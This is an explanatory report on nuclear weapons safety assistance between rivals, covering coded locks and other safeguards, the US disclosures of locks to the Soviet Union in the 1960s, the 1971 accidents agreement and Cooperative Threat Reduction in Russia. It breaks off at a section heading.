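# Nuclear weapons safety assistance between rivals without arms limits

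## What is nuclear weapons safety assistance, and why would a state give it to a rival?

Nuclear weapons safety assistance is help that one nuclear-armed state gives another to keep the recipient's weapons from exploding by accident or coming under unauthorized control. It can be knowledge, equipment, training or money, and the two states need not be allies. In its pure form, the help makes the weapons better guarded or harder to set off by mistake without changing the size or purpose of the arsenal.

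Specialists distinguish a nuclear weapon's safety, which is protection against accidental detonation, for example in a fire or a fall, from its security, which is protection against theft, seizure or unauthorized use. American officials use the word "surety" to cover safety, security and control over use. "Safety assistance" covers help with either safety or security.

### Four dangers

A nuclear weapon may detonate by accident, for example when a bomber crashes with its bombs aboard or lightning strikes a warhead in transit. In unauthorized use, the people who hold the weapon, such as a missile crew or a mutinous garrison, fire it without an order. Theft puts the weapon in the hands of someone who was never meant to have it. Finally, the lawful leadership may order the weapon's use, and the crew may obey.

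*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan 2019), a framework written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the pathways to nuclear use slightly differently, into doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental. Doctrinal use follows a state's declared policy, while escalatory use grows out of a crisis or conflict. *How do non state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict* (Peczeli 2023) uses UNIDIR definitions that put lost and stolen weapons under unauthorized use, along with rogue officials. For a study of assistance, it makes more sense to combine the doctrinal and escalatory pathways, since both normally begin with a lawful order and a lock that permits one also permits the other. Theft should be a separate category, because a fence may stop a thief but does little to stop an officer who already works inside it.

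Safety assistance can reduce the risk of accident, unauthorized use and theft, but its devices are deliberately built not to block an order from the lawful leadership. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on how the country protects its own weapons, sets out what insiders call the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The president alone holds that authority. Every device described below helps prevent unintended or unauthorized detonation and must not stop the weapon from working when its use is ordered, so a state that received all the American devices could still start a nuclear war whenever its leader chose.

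### How the protections work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In peacetime the crew has the weapon but not the code, which higher command provides with a valid order. A rebellious soldier or a thief therefore cannot arm the weapon until he finds a way around the lock. The earliest PALs were little more than a lock in the firing system. Later designs encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly. Some American weapons also have a system that wrecks critical parts when it senses tampering, or a control that lets the custodians disable the warhead. A PAL guards mainly against unauthorized use and secondarily against theft, but it does not make the explosive inside the warhead any less likely to go off in a fire.

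An environmental sensing device prevents a weapon from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real flight. A ballistic missile's warhead leaves the atmosphere and reenters it in a predictable sequence, and the arming circuit stays open until instruments such as accelerometers register that sequence. A warhead that drops from a crane or burns in a truck doesn't go through it. Neither does a stolen warhead that someone tries to set off on the ground, which is why the Department of Defense considers the device both a safety and a control measure. The device doesn't protect against a crew that launches its missile without permission, because the warhead then goes through the flight conditions required for arming.

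Modern American warheads use these signals as part of a larger system for preventing accidents. A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the weapon and keeps out stray electricity. Two independent switches, called stronglinks, control the way through it. Each opens only to its own complex pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or static is very unlikely to imitate, and a wrong pattern locks the switch. A person must enter one of the patterns, which the weapon may not store. The flight sensors usually supply the other. Other components, called weaklinks, are needed in order to fire the weapon and fail at fairly low levels of heat or shock, so a fire hot enough to break down the barrier will already have disabled the weapon.

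American designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each credible accident. Engineers use testing and analysis to judge whether a design meets these requirements, since there have been far too few accidents to confirm it from experience.

A nuclear warhead contains a conventional explosive that compresses the nuclear material. The ordinary kind may go off in a crash or when a bullet hits it, which can scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion. Insensitive high explosive, based on a compound known as TATB, is so hard to set off by shock or heat that American standards treat the chance of accidental ignition as negligible. It is also heavier and bulkier, so the United States has left it out of some weapons.

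Some protections are procedures rather than devices. The two-person rule forbids anyone to handle a weapon or its codes alone. In the American version, each person must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, and must have passed a background investigation, a medical screening and an interview. Crews of the Minuteman, an American land-based missile, have to turn two keys at the same moment in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against unauthorized use, theft by insiders and some human error, but it fails if the two people conspire.

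Physical protection is the most familiar measure and is aimed mainly at theft. Sensors detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, and fences and vault doors slow the intruder down so that guards can arrive before the last barrier is breached. If the guards arrive too late, American rules require them to take any action necessary to recover the weapon. Inventories can reveal thefts that fences don't prevent, such as an employee carrying a component out through the gate, because the count will no longer match the records.

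### How deep the help goes

These protections vary widely in how deeply they involve the weapon itself, and this largely determines what a rival can offer and what the recipient will accept.

The most limited form of help is a general idea, such as that weapons should have coded locks, that nobody should be alone with a weapon, or that custodians need screening. American officials told the Soviets about locks in the 1960s at roughly this level of detail. A general idea takes almost no effort to share and reveals little. The Department of Defense publishes its chapter on weapons safety, so a weapons designer in Beijing can read why a firing circuit should have two independent switches and a part that fails early. The chapter contains no circuit diagrams, so the designer would have to work out the rest alone.

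Assistance goes further when the donor provides equipment and training to protect stored weapons, such as fences, alarms, vault doors, inventory computers and instruction for guards. The donor has to learn something about the storage site but doesn't need to learn about the warhead. Access is difficult to arrange because the donor would like to check that the equipment it paid for is in place, and the site is one of the recipient's most secret.

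Components built into the weapon are the most intrusive form of help. A sensing device has to match the warhead's arming circuit and the flight of its missile, so either the donor reveals much of its own technology or the recipient reveals its warhead. The recipient also has to trust that a part designed by its adversary will let the weapon work when its own leader orders its use. Locks are not always built in. The American definition of a permissive action link (PAL) includes equipment attached to the outside of a weapon system, and such a lock discloses less than one buried in the electronics. Insensitive high explosive is the most intrusive component, because it is heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive and may not fit a warhead designed around the ordinary kind.

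Fences and guards are the easiest help to give, and they protect against theft. Protecting a weapon against fire, lightning and crashes requires changes inside the warhead, where a rival is least welcome. Assistance between adversaries is therefore likely to focus mainly on security and leave most safety work, in the narrow sense of preventing accidents, to the recipient's own engineers.

### Why help a rival at all

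Suppose a warhead explodes at a Russian naval base during a confrontation with the United States. Russian leaders would have to decide quickly, with damaged communications, whether it was an accident or the start of an attack. If they mistook an accident for an attack, they might retaliate against American cities. An unauthorized launch would be even worse, since the missile might well be aimed at the United States, and a stolen weapon could be used anywhere. On this reasoning, a state can protect itself by paying to make a rival's weapons safer.

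In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), Washington and Moscow listed guarding against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons among the measures needed to avert a war. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, they also arranged for immediate notification and reserved the "hot line" between the two capitals for situations that needed prompt clarification. Each side pledged to maintain and improve its own safeguards by whatever measures it considered necessary, but neither promised to help the other do so, as a state providing safety assistance does.

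No government wants an accident at its own base, but a state may still need help preventing one because it lacks knowledge or money. Safety also competes with other things a military wants. Even the United States, with long experience and a large budget, trades safety features against performance and does not fit every one of them to every warhead. And a state weighing the damage an accident could do will tend to count damage to itself more carefully than damage to its enemies. This gives the donor a reason to help make the recipient's weapons safer than the recipient would make them alone.

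One weakness of this argument is that no nuclear accident has ever set off a nuclear exchange, so there is no record from which to calculate how likely a state is to make the fatal mistake of reading an accident as an attack. How much a donor should pay depends on how likely one thinks that mistake is.

Proposals for such help draw three objections. The first is that safer weapons may embolden the recipient to take more risks or build more weapons, which has to be tested against how recipients behaved. The second is that the help may look like approval of an arsenal the donor officially opposes. The third is that a donor that explains its protections may reveal secrets about its own warheads or how to defeat the locks on them.

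### What "without arms limits" means

Arms limits are agreed restrictions on the number, type or deployment of weapons. Help is "without arms limits" when the recipient does not have to agree to any, such as cuts or a freeze, to get the help or to keep receiving it. A rough test is whether the help would continue if the recipient added a hundred warheads. The test is harder to apply when one budget pays for both guarding warheads and scrapping missiles.

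"Without arms limits" means that the help is not conditional on limits, though the same two states may well have an arms treaty in force. Diplomats treat safety assistance and arms control as separable. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Illustrative Compendium* (2026) sorts a decade of official proposals into eight categories, only one of which is arms control and disarmament.

The distinction matters more now than it did a year ago because the treaty limits are gone. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces (the long-range weapons each can use to strike the other's homeland), expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic weapons (Council on Foreign Relations, *Nukes Without Limits*). Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits for a year, though without verification (Federation of American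 Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but this restraint is voluntary and either side can end it at any time.

China was never under such a cap. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A state so far behind has little reason to accept limits. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the superpower model of arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers and argues for looking beyond that model.

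The three governments have moved a short way in that direction. Meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they also set out no steps towards limits or for managing the risks. Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. It is uncertain whether talks about risk will last longer than talks about numbers of weapons. Chinese and American officials last met to discuss arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue afterwards, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

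## How did the United States share weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the 1960s?

In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union that it was fitting American nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links. American officials and scientists explained in general terms what the locks did, but they didn't provide any locks or designs or ask for anything in return.

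Most public information about the episode comes from the American side. *Newsweek* ran a story about it in 1969 under the headline "Shh! Let's Tell the Russians". In 1987 Peter Stein and Peter Feaver published a history of the locks, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, and Dan Caldwell, a political scientist, wrote about them in the journal *Survival*. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) draws on this earlier work to compare several cases of help between rivals. These accounts are much more informative about what Washington said than about what Moscow did with the information.

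### Locks for weapons in Europe

The United States developed the locks to control its own weapons in allied countries. By 1960 it kept nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, some already loaded on allied aircraft. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a German airfield where a plane with working nuclear weapons stood ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told Agnew he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

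Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sent Kennedy a report on the state of the weapons in Europe, and he stopped dispersing more weapons to allies. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, began a crash effort to build a coded electromechanical lock. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unenthusiastic, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that readiness mattered more. The lock was first called a "prescribed action link", but its backers changed "prescribed" to "permissive" in the hope that the military would find the word less restrictive.

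Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote him a memorandum setting out the options for locking weapons overseas, with completion dates and costs (President and the Bomb, *NSA, Secret Memorandum from Jerome Bert Wiesner, Science Adviser to President Kennedy*, 2018). Kennedy made his choice in National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, which covered nuclear weapons in the European theatre (President and the Bomb, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, 2018).

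President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 paper that gave the lock project the highest national priority and an August 1963 paper on a lock for Minuteman, a missile based in the United States. American officials were therefore describing the locks to the Soviets while their own forces were still getting them.

### What the Americans told the Soviets

The first disclosure came in 1961, before Kennedy's order, when the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular American weekly, published an article prepared with the Pentagon's help on the control of nuclear weapons. Soviet embassy staff could have bought a copy, but it is unclear how far the Pentagon had Soviet readers in mind, since it also had good reason to reassure Americans.

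The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the administration a more specific reason to address Moscow. In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (1996), Frketic, Harrison and two other American officers argued that the United States should be ready to offer safety assistance to new nuclear states. They quoted at length from Caldwell's article about the crisis. Caldwell noted that the Soviet Union never put its missile forces on full alert, and that Kennedy's advisers thought one reason was that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own command and control. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, then decided to make the Soviet leadership aware of the American locks.

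Their inference about the missing alert may have been wrong. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the early Soviet long-range missiles were few and could not stay at high readiness. They stood on duty without their warheads, which units of the 12th Main Directorate, the custodian of the Soviet stockpile, stored separately. A full alert would have meant mounting the stored warheads on missiles during a crisis with an opponent that had far more weapons. Soviet leaders could have had good reasons to avoid that even if they trusted every officer involved.

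Events in Cuba show how the Soviets kept control of nuclear weapons without locks. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander on the island, never received independent authority to use them. His superiors drafted an order granting it, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, declined to sign. During the crisis Malinovsky cabled Pliev twice to forbid any nuclear use without explicit permission from Moscow. Pliev's warheads were also stored away from the missiles. The arrangement held, but it depended on that separation and on officers following orders. There was no such separation at sea, where, Podvig notes, the Soviet navy transferred custody of nuclear torpedoes and early naval missiles to the crew once the weapons were aboard a ship.

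On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the crisis, John McNaughton, an aide to McNamara, described the American lock system in general terms in a public speech at an international arms control symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. The speech put the Pentagon's authority behind information that might otherwise have looked like journalism or disinformation.

The administration also used scientists as go-betweens. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one met, brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear dangers. Before the 1963 meeting in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, officials briefed American academics on the locks, and according to the reports that Caldwell cites, the Americans explained the system to their Soviet counterparts there. Soviet officials also heard about the locks at a 1963 meeting in Chicago. In a conversation,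 unlike at a speech, a Soviet scientist could ask questions and carry the answers home to people who built weapons.

American law helps explain why the government chose speeches and conversations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned the transfer of nuclear weapons information to any other state and set severe penalties. As Frketic and colleagues recount, Congress loosened the ban in 1954 and 1958, but only for allies. An official who gave a Soviet engineer the drawings of a lock would have been in serious legal trouble. Officials could describe locks in general terms in a speech without that risk, and without an agreement with Moscow or a vote in Congress.

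The sharing also came without conditions, unlike an earlier American idea for nuclear cooperation. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested a covenant under which Washington would share information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb in war, if the Soviet Union stopped trying to build one. The proposal went nowhere, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Stimson's bargain needed both governments to agree. By 1962 the Soviets had an arsenal, and McNaughton could give his speech in Michigan without their consent. The disclosures of 1962 and 1963 were free of arms limits because they did not depend on how many warheads the Soviets built.

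### The debate in Washington

Officials who favoured telling the Soviets argued that Soviet knowledge of the locks made the United States safer, since an unauthorized Soviet launch might well be aimed at it. Caldwell wrote that members of the administration thought central control by the civilian leadership in Moscow served both countries. Kennedy's advisers had told him about more than 60 incidents involving American nuclear weapons, and according to Frketic and colleagues, the fear of "war by accident" drove his interest in sharing safeguards. Most of these incidents were accidents that a coded lock does little to prevent, but they showed him that a large and experienced nuclear force could go wrong in ways that nobody at the top had intended.

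The disclosures could also reassure Moscow about American weapons, even if the Soviets never built locks of their own. Soviet leaders had long objected to any arrangement that might let West Germany use nuclear weapons, and the first locks were going onto the weapons that German pilots might fly. If the Soviets believed the description, they had a little less reason to fear a launch from a German airfield without Washington's order.

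Opponents of sharing the locks started from the same reading of the Cuban crisis. If weak control had kept the Soviets from going to full alert in 1962, then a Soviet Union that trusted its locks might do so in the next crisis. Full alert would be dangerous even if every weapon were under perfect control. Missiles on full alert can launch quickly, so the United States would have less warning of an attack and would feel pressure to raise its own readiness, and each side might mistake the other's preparations for the start of a war. On this view, the Soviets' distrust of their own officers was useful to the United States, so it made no sense to help reduce it.

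The opponents also expected political trouble at home. The United States had just come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the administration was proposing to advise the Soviets on keeping such missiles secure. Critics in Congress could have attacked the proposal on those grounds without understanding how the locks worked.

The argument about alerts was serious, but it depended on two assumptions. Distrust of their own officers had to be a main reason the Soviets held back in 1962, and knowing about American locks had to be enough to remove that distrust. Podvig's account casts doubt on the first assumption because it describes practical reasons for holding back that no lock would have changed. It also suggests that the later rise in readiness came from new missiles. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles in silos that could stay ready for long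 periods, and it started to keep warheads mounted on them. Once crews had control of missiles with mounted warheads, the case for some kind of lock became much stronger, which supports the officials who wanted the Soviets to know about locks.

The advocates' argument also had a weakness, because it assumed that the Soviets needed to be told. Outsiders in 1962 could not easily see how tightly Moscow controlled its warheads, and Americans who had just discovered how loosely their own were controlled in Europe may have expected the same elsewhere.

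The administration went ahead, but limited the political risk by never announcing a programme of assistance and by letting scientists do part of the talking. Officials were still considering the idea after Kennedy's death. In 1965 a committee on nuclear proliferation chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices and with something else that the censor deleted from the published text. A member of the committee later told Caldwell that it had considered offering the locks to other nuclear states, so Caldwell thought it plausible that the deleted words referred to the locks. If so, a senior American panel was by then ready to discuss offering more than general descriptions of them, and to treat the Soviet Union much like Britain and France, which were allies.

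### Why a description was enough

The earliest locks were simple. The first category of American PAL was an electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code. A competent Soviet engineer could have quickly sketched a version after hearing that the Americans had put a coded switch in the arming circuit of their weapons and that higher command kept the code. The Soviet Union had been building nuclear weapons for more than a decade and had many people who could design such a switch.

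The more useful information was about American choices. A designer in Moscow who proposed a lock in 1962 would have faced the same objection the Joint Chiefs raised in Washington, that it might keep a weapon from working when it was needed. He could now reply that the United States, which worried about readiness as much as anyone, had studied the problem and accepted the lock, a one-sentence argument that carries weight in a bureaucracy.

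The Soviets still had to do most of the work. To use a lock, a country has to decide who holds the codes, how the codes reach a crew whose communications an enemy is attacking, and what happens if the people who hold them are dead. It also has to put the lock where a thief with tools and time can't wire around it, and weapons laboratories guard the details of how to do that most closely. McNaughton's general description could not have settled any of these questions for a Soviet weapon.

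Later locks were harder to describe in a speech. One later American design could be unlocked with any of six six-digit codes, and designers placed the mechanism deeper in the warhead. If the United States had waited until the 1980s to start telling the Soviets about locks, it could have explained the general idea just as easily, but that idea would have covered a much smaller share of what American engineers knew.

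### Did the Soviets adopt locks because of what they heard?

The Soviet Union eventually put locks on its nuclear weapons. Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on the Soviet military, wrote about them in the 1985 book *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*. Drawing on his chapter, Frketic and colleagues report that the Soviets apparently installed PALs on their shorter-range weapons and comparable mechanical and electronic locks on their long-range ones. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that, according to Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, and a second specialist named Pavlov, all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership. American submarine missiles had no such locks at the time, so in this respect the Soviets had gone further than the United States, which had told them about the idea.

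Showing that the American disclosures caused this is much harder. The most direct evidence concerns Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. Frketic and colleagues say that Tolubko, writing in 1984 and 1986, acknowledged that modern Soviet missiles had automated functions resembling PALs and that the Soviets had received the early American information. But their only reference for this is Meyer's chapter, which came out in 1985 and can't have reported anything Tolubko wrote in 1986. The claim may still be right about the 1984 article, but even then it would show only that the Soviets received the information, not that they acted on it.

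Russian accounts point towards domestic causes. Podvig draws heavily on *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet rocket forces who worked on their command systems. In the first decade of the Soviet arsenal, the nuclear industry stored the weapons as components, which specialized crews had to assemble. The armed forces received them only when necessary, apparently after a joint decision by political and military leaders. In 1958 the organization that became the 12th Main Directorate took over handling the weapons and kept them in its own depots. An order to release them carried authorization codes that units compared with codes they already held. As far as anyone can tell, Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. Because the Soviet Union kept its weapons this way, it had little need for locks inside the warheads,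 and Podvig writes that devices similar to PALs came "much later".

Once missiles sat in silos with their warheads mounted and in the crew's custody, a locked depot could no longer prevent an officer from launching one. At about the same time, rival Soviet design bureaus were fighting over which missiles to build next, in a dispute that insiders called the "small civil war". A high-level commission settled it by recommending that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That strategy needed a command system that could deliver an order during a nuclear war and would never deliver one by mistake. The designers studied questions such as how many people should take part in the decision. Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, recalled that they aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

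The Soviet system doesn't look like a copy of the American one. In peacetime the Soviet equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then normally wait for confirmation that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and only then could the leadership order retaliation. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not give the order alone, whereas an American president can. The American lock of 1962 was a switch in a weapon, meant to stop an ally's pilot or a thief, while the Soviet arrangement blocked the path of the order and was part of a much larger plan for surviving a first strike.

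The British case is another reason not to give the disclosures too much credit. Frketic and colleagues cite strong evidence that the United States demonstrated PALs to Britain, its closest nuclear ally, and that Britain decided not to adopt them. The British had a better look at the locks than the Soviets ever got. Whether a state installs locks seems to depend more on how it deploys its weapons and how far it trusts its officers than on whether it knows such locks exist.

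The American disclosures may have played a modest role, by helping Soviet advocates of locks win an argument sooner or by giving engineers a starting point. Several years passed between the speech in Ann Arbor and the Soviet redesign, which was enough time for such an influence, and the Soviet record is so fragmentary that it might have left no public trace. But the Soviets would very probably have built locks anyway. They had their own reasons to want tight control and the technical ability to get it, and the need became pressing when they started to keep warheads on missiles. A Soviet memorandum from the mid-1960s that cited the American example would change this judgement, but neither Podvig nor Frketic and colleagues mention one.

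The United States gave up almost nothing by making the disclosures, so even a small chance that they would lead the Soviet Union to adopt locks a year or two sooner would still have justified them, unless the fear about alerts was well founded.

Coded locks also have a limit, because they protect the authority of whoever controls the codes, and in a coup it may be unclear who that is. This limit became visible in August 1991, when hard-line officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Blair, three senior Soviet commanders agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it unsettling that the main obstacle to nuclear use had been the opposition of individual military chiefs.

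### The accidents agreement of 1971

The United States tried once more to tell the Soviets about locks during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969 and were the two countries' first sustained effort to cap their long-range weapons. Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators, told Caldwell that his side was prepared to provide information about PALs in the parallel talks on preventing accidents. The Soviet representatives expressed no interest, and the Americans did not provide it.

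Graybeal doesn't explain why in his recollection. The Soviets may have thought they had nothing to learn, since by then they were redesigning their own command system. They may also have suspected that a conversation about locks would lead to questions about how Soviet weapons worked. At Dubrovnik they could listen to an American explanation without revealing anything, but in a formal negotiation a delegate would have found it awkward to accept technical information and offer none.

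The two governments settled for an agreement that required no exchange of technology. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* commits each side to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary", so a government that decided its safeguards were already good enough would not be in breach. The agreement sets no technical standard and doesn't mention locks. It also provides for no inspection, so neither side could check whether the other had improved anything.

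The other obligations are more concrete. If an incident might involve a nuclear detonation, the weapon's owner must notify the other side and make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each side must also report signs of interference with its missile warning systems, or unidentified objects that those systems detect, if these could create a risk of war. Each must give advance notice of test launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. The two governments must keep each other informed, but the physical work of preventing an accident or dealing with a damaged weapon stays with the owner.

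The agreement had a close but limited connection to the arms talks. According to the State Department's account of the negotiations, early SALT discussions revealed a shared concern about accidental war, and the two delegations set up working groups to address it. One worked on exchanging information after a nuclear incident, and the other on improving the hot line. The hot line dated from 1963, and the two countries first used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. By the summer of 1971, both groups had draft agreements ready.

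The governments signed both drafts on 30 September 1971 without waiting for a deal on arms limits, and both came into force that day. The first SALT accords, which limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, followed in May 1972. The accidents agreement does not mention the size of either arsenal and has no expiry date, so it would have stayed in force if the talks on arms limits had collapsed.

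Still, the arms talks made the accidents agreement easier to reach. They supplied the negotiators, the meeting place and a political reason to show early progress. Although the agreement imposed no arms limits, the same officials later oversaw both it and the limits. In 1972 the two countries created a Standing Consultative Commission to review how they were carrying out the SALT accords. In 1985 American and Soviet representatives used one of its sessions in Geneva to sign a "common understanding" on the accidents agreement and another on the treaty limiting missile defences, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported.

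## What did Cooperative Threat Reduction do for Russia's warheads, and how separate was it from arms control?

Under the 1971 accidents agreement, each government paid for its own safeguards. In 1991, the United States began to pay for some of the Soviet Union's as that country fell apart. Through Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), it bought fences, alarms and railcars to protect Russian warheads, but it spent more on destroying weapons and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them.

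Congress created the programme in November 1991, three months after the failed coup against Gorbachev. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed it as an amendment, which passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8 and made up to $400 million of the American defence budget available. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012), supporters feared that someone might seize, steal, sell or use a warhead if the Soviet system of custody broke down. Many in Congress expected American officials to fly in, safeguard the weapons and help take them apart quickly. But the two governments first had to negotiate a legal agreement on customs and the status of American staff, which they signed in June 1992. They then argued for years about secrecy.

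### Destroying missiles and guarding warheads

More than half of CTR's money went to destroying weapons and their delivery systems. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range forces, required much of this work, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could not easily afford it. The programme helped them take 768 land-based intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine missiles and 155 heavy bombers out of service, and deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Because this work was arms control financed by the United States, it provides little evidence on whether safety assistance can work without arms limits.

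Guarding warheads is a better test than destroying missiles of how separate American assistance was from arms control. Destroying a missile leaves its warhead intact, and the warhead may then stay in a depot for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the American effort to protect these weapons in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). At that time, unclassified American estimates put the Russian stockpile at 18,000 to 25,000 warheads. Pentagon officials told GAO that the storage sites might hold warheads for both long-range and shorter-range weapons, as well as warheads that Russia had already marked for dismantling. Securing such a site therefore also protects warheads that Russia means to keep.

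The original law was narrower, authorizing help to "transport, store, disable, and safeguard weapons in connection with their destruction". A warhead that Russia planned to put back on a missile did not obviously qualify. American officials spent the next two decades deciding, item by item, how much they could help protect such warheads without appearing to support the Russian nuclear force.

The Pentagon ran CTR and dealt with the 12th Main Directorate, the custodian of Russia's stockpile. The Energy Department, which builds America's warheads, ran a parallel programme that began with nuclear material and later expanded to include warheads held by the Russian navy. Many analysts call both programmes CTR, although strictly the name covers only the Pentagon's.

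### Trains and containers

The two governments found it easier to agree on moving and storing warheads than on destroying them. This work was also urgent, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were sending Soviet warheads back to Russia, and security experts considered warheads highly vulnerable to theft in transit.

The United States first supplied armoured blankets to shield warheads from attack during transport, at a cost of about $3 million. It also paid to refit 100 cargo railcars and 15 cars for their guards, adding sensors that detect tampering and intrusion, fire detectors and thermal insulation. It supplied 150 hardened containers that locked the warheads inside and protected them from small-arms fire and accidents. The Pentagon bought vehicles and training for the crews who would respond if a warhead train crashed.

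The insulation, fire detectors and containers improved safety in the narrow sense, by making a fire or collision less likely to reach a warhead. They were all outside the weapon, so Russian engineers did not have to explain arming circuits to Americans. The two countries' weapons laboratories discussed the safety of the warhead itself under a separate 1994 agreement.

Washington tried to limit its transport help to warheads that were leaving service. It paid the fee Russia's railways ministry charged for each warhead train, but only for trips to places where Russia was dismantling warheads or gathering them into fewer depots. By early 2003 it had paid for 153 shipments, which the Pentagon estimated had moved two to three thousand warheads. The shipments stopped from November 2004 to May 2005 while the two governments settled how much the Americans could learn about them.

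Russia's Ministry of Defence also asked for new railcars because the old ones were wearing out. The Pentagon hesitated, partly because new cars might make it easier for Russia to move deployed warheads. It later agreed to buy up to 100 as old cars left service, and it verified that Russia had eliminated 38 of the old ones. Replacing old cars improved the fleet without necessarily enlarging it, so the arrangement limited railcars but not warheads.

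Helping with weapons that Russia was keeping was much harder, as the effort to count warheads shows. In 1995 the two defence ministries began work on a computerized inventory of all Russia's nuclear weapons, linking 19 sites. In 2001 the Russian ministry restricted the system to warheads it planned to dismantle, excluding its operational arsenal. By 2003 the Pentagon had committed $45 million to the project, and the computers were in warehouses. A complete inventory could have revealed a theft from any part of the stockpile. It would also have given Russia's main rival a reason to ask for a full count of its weapons, although GAO does not say whether this was why Russia narrowed the project.

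### Fences and the two phases of upgrades

The 12th Main Directorate told the Pentagon it needed 123 kilometres of new perimeter fencing for 52 locations. It would not say where the locations were or how many storage sites Russia had, because it considered this classified or sensitive. The Pentagon bought all 123 kilometres anyway. The fence had three layers with sensors to detect intruders, and the first deliveries arrived in late 1997.

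Russia had agreed to install the fencing at its own expense. By spring 2002 the Ministry of Defence reported that it had put up 42 kilometres, about a third of the total, and was more than two years behind schedule. According to the Pentagon, the ministry lacked the money to pay experienced contractors, who would have cost about $1 million a kilometre, or about $81 million for the remaining 81 kilometres. The Pentagon would not pay unless its people could visit the sites, which the ministry refused to allow.

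Fencing was part of the cheaper of two phases of work. For about $1 million a site, the United States could quickly strengthen the perimeter with measures such as fences, guard towers and vehicle barriers at the gates. This required little study of the site, but it protected mainly against outsiders. For about $10 million a site, the United States could install a full system that also controlled which employees entered the storage areas and detected anyone who opened a bunker without permission. To design that system, American specialists first had to study each site's weaknesses, which they could not do from photographs of a standard fence.

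The more expensive phase addressed what may have been the greater danger, insiders who knew the security systems and procedures. In 1999 a senior member of the Russian Ministry of Defence called their knowledge the main threat to warhead security. In Soviet times the state had watched these employees closely and punished violations severely, but its ability to do so had weakened. The Pentagon therefore also supplied drug and alcohol tests and polygraphs to screen people who worked near warheads, along with shooting ranges and simulators to train the guards.

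### Why the navy let Americans in

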